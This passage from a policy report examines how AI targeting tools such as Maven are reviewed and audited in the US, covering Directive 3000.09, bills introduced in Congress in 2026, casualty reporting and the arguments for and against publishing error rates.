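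It is less clear whether software that only proposes targets needs such a review. A government could call it an office tool, or accept that it is part of a method of warfare because it changes how the force chooses whom to attack. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that the Pentagon require these reviews for decision-support systems. But a single review before deployment would be out of date if officers later changed the threshold, as they reportedly did with Lavender.

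The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The act requires developers of "high-risk" civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to state how accurate their products are. An army can buy targeting software without such a statement. If a police force used the same software, the exclusion would no longer apply.

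### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

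The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense quoted an earlier official statement indicating that no program had yet needed a senior review. Either none had been autonomous and lethal enough to require one, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The Pentagon's later statements were more ambiguous.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive does not cover decision-support systems. Maven suggests a target and a person orders the attack, so the software does not count as a weapon. Software that helps people choose 1,000 targets in a day therefore does not need the senior review that a drone choosing its own target may need. The exemption relies on the person approving each target to catch the software's mistakes.

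President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on June 5, 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and called for security and reliability tests, as Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration would use the update to weaken safeguards.

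### Proposals in Congress

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several bills on military AI that senators introduced in May and June 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to setting an error-rate requirement. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition for a waiver is that the system's error rate not exceed that of trained human operators.

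That test depends on how accurately anyone has measured how often human operators' strikes kill civilians. In Iraq, the American-led coalition reported that one in 157 of its airstrikes had killed civilians, while reporters who visited three areas found a rate of about one in five. An autonomous weapon that killed civilians in one strike out of 20 would look much worse than the human operators by the coalition's figure and much better by the reporters'. A fair comparison would require auditors to investigate human and autonomous strikes in the same way.

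The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its version of the annual defense bill but removed the waiver, which makes the ban stricter. The error-rate test was a condition for the waiver, so removing the waiver seems to have removed the test too.

The committee's bill would also create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and the House version has a similar reporting program. The repository would help engineers find recurring faults, but nobody could calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many times each system was used. It would also omit any failure that nobody recognized, such as a farmer recorded as an enemy killed in action.

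Just Security found that few of the Senate proposals specifically required reports of civilian harm. None systematically required assessing the risk to civilians before deployment, and none dealt with investigations after a strike that AI had contributed to.

The House bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that can "materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change." He said human planning teams have built-in checks because they combine people with different expertise, whereas it can be almost impossible to understand how AI reached a decision. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also supported oversight but worried that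 Congress might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

The House passed its defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before because of the Iran war. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) indicates that the Senate text was still the committee's version in mid-October. Just Security thought it highly likely that some AI safeguards would become law in 2026, but the House had voted to attach the defense bill to a disputed voting law, which made the defense bill's passage harder to predict.

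The previous year's defense act may be more useful for measuring errors. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it created a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could include the models' error rates in actual use, but only if the team decides to measure them.

### Public reporting of deaths

President Obama's executive order of July 2016 required the director of national intelligence to publish each year the number of counterterrorism strikes by the military and the CIA outside areas of active hostilities, with estimates of the combatants and non-combatants killed. The director also had to give general reasons for any differences between these figures and outside counts.

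The government published the figures for 2016 but not for 2017. President Trump revoked the requirement in March 2019 (Gigafact, *Under an Obama-era policy, were some male bystanders killed in drone strikes*, 2020). The White House called it superfluous, partly because Congress had passed a law in 2017 requiring an annual Pentagon report on civilian casualties.

The Pentagon's report left out the CIA, so it was not an adequate replacement. The law also required a list of operations known or reasonably suspected to have harmed civilians, but not the total number of strikes, so readers couldn't use the list to calculate how often strikes harmed civilians.

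In June 2026 the Pentagon barred its staff from citing casualty figures as authoritative if they come from groups the United States has designated as terrorist, from government bodies those groups control, or from sources that rely on either. The restriction appears in *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (Department of War, 2026), which implements part of a 2024 law. The stated reason is that such groups inflate or hide deaths for their own benefit.

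If staff have no credible figure, they must decline to give an estimate. That is better than counting unidentified people as enemies, but it can discard useful information. For example, investigators might know only that three of a strike's ten victims were young children, and that fact would be lost.

### What each possible auditor can see

| Possible auditor | What it can examine | Main limitation |
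|---|---|---|
| Operational testers | Classified test results and troops using the system | Mostly test before wide deployment |
| Civilian-protection staff | Target files and strike records | Work within the organization they assess |
| Inspector general | Classified files and staff across the Pentagon | The defense secretary can block audits involving sensitive operations |
| Congress | Classified briefings, documents and testimony | Needs a majority willing to demand answers |
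| Contractors | Software performance and, where the military permits, logs | Have a commercial interest in the result |
| Outside casualty recorders | Witnesses, local records and satellite images | Can't see scores, unflagged cases or most strike logs |

A credible audit would probably need both the system's records, which official bodies can get, and independent evidence about the people it classified, which casualty recorders are often better at finding.

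In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, Operational Test and Evaluation, from 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there. The armed services still run their own tests, but they are less independent because they want the systems they are testing.

Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the administration ended the Pentagon's wider civilian-protection program in 2025. Fewer than 20 of its roughly 166 staff remained by the time of the Minab strike. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's own team was still down to one person in July 2026.

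Many of the rules these people carried out still exist. The June 2026 memo on casualty figures cites the Pentagon's 2023 instruction on civilian harm as current policy. The administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine, but a defense official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress would first have to change the law (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). Keeping the center open doesn't guarantee that it has enough staff to investigate strikes.

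President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with the inspectors general of many other agencies. The office can still audit military programs, but officials who expect to lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding may be less willing to investigate.

Congress could ask for many of the missing numbers. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions lawmakers could ask defense officials about AI targeting and protections for civilians. To learn an error rate, lawmakers would need to ask how many flags the military had checked, how it chose them, and what evidence the checkers used.

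### Changes after the Minab strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

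These changes address a cause of the mistake, because public sources could have contradicted the old label on the school. Suppose a list of 1,000 buildings includes 20 civilian ones with wrong labels, and the software warns about 16 of them and about 49 (5%) of the other 980 buildings. If analysts spent two hours on each of the 65 warnings, they could find the 16 civilian buildings in only 130 hours, or one day's work for 13 people on ten-hour shifts.

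The other four would remain on the list, perhaps with less scrutiny than before. Central Command does not appear to have published the real system's miss rate or false-alarm rate. Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so someone has to fix the record after each warning, or the error may return in the next target list.

Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the system recommended the school site. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have approved the recommendation.

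### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the House's bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. It also reports critics' argument that AI could propose targets faster than people could verify them.

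The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The hearing notice also raises the question of whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient. None of the witnesses represented the Pentagon or a contractor, so the hearing was a poor way to obtain error rates. The commission can publicize problems but can't pass legislation.

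### The case for secrecy

The military has good reasons to keep some of this information secret. If fighters knew which features the software used, they could change their behavior or lead it to flag civilians. Target files can also expose informants and reveal which communications an intelligence agency can intercept.

Those reasons apply less to an overall error rate. An enemy who knew that 12% of a system's flags were wrong would learn little about how to hide. The miss rate is more sensitive because fighters could use it to estimate their chance of escaping detection, and results broken down by district could show them where to go. An agency could publish the share of flags that were wrong and give the more sensitive figures only to auditors with security clearances.

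Officials already release some information about how these systems perform. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted a sworn declaration about the chatbot Grok in a lawsuit over its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said the government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped forces use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If the Pentagon can disclose the number of targets and the speed of the attacks, it has a weaker case for keeping an overall error rate secret.

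Independent reviewers have examined secret files and published their conclusions before. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government body, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It reported finding no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. A similar board for targeting would need the power to choose its own sample of cases and to hear from witnesses outside the military. It would also need protection from political pressure, since President Trump removed the privacy board's Democratic members in January 2025 and left it with too few members to conduct much of its business.

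Another possible compromise is to delay publication. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would let the Pentagon postpone telling Congress about certain high-risk AI systems if immediate disclosure could endanger national security. The same approach could apply to publishing error rates, with a fixed release date so that officials couldn't keep extending the delay the way they have with the Minab findings.
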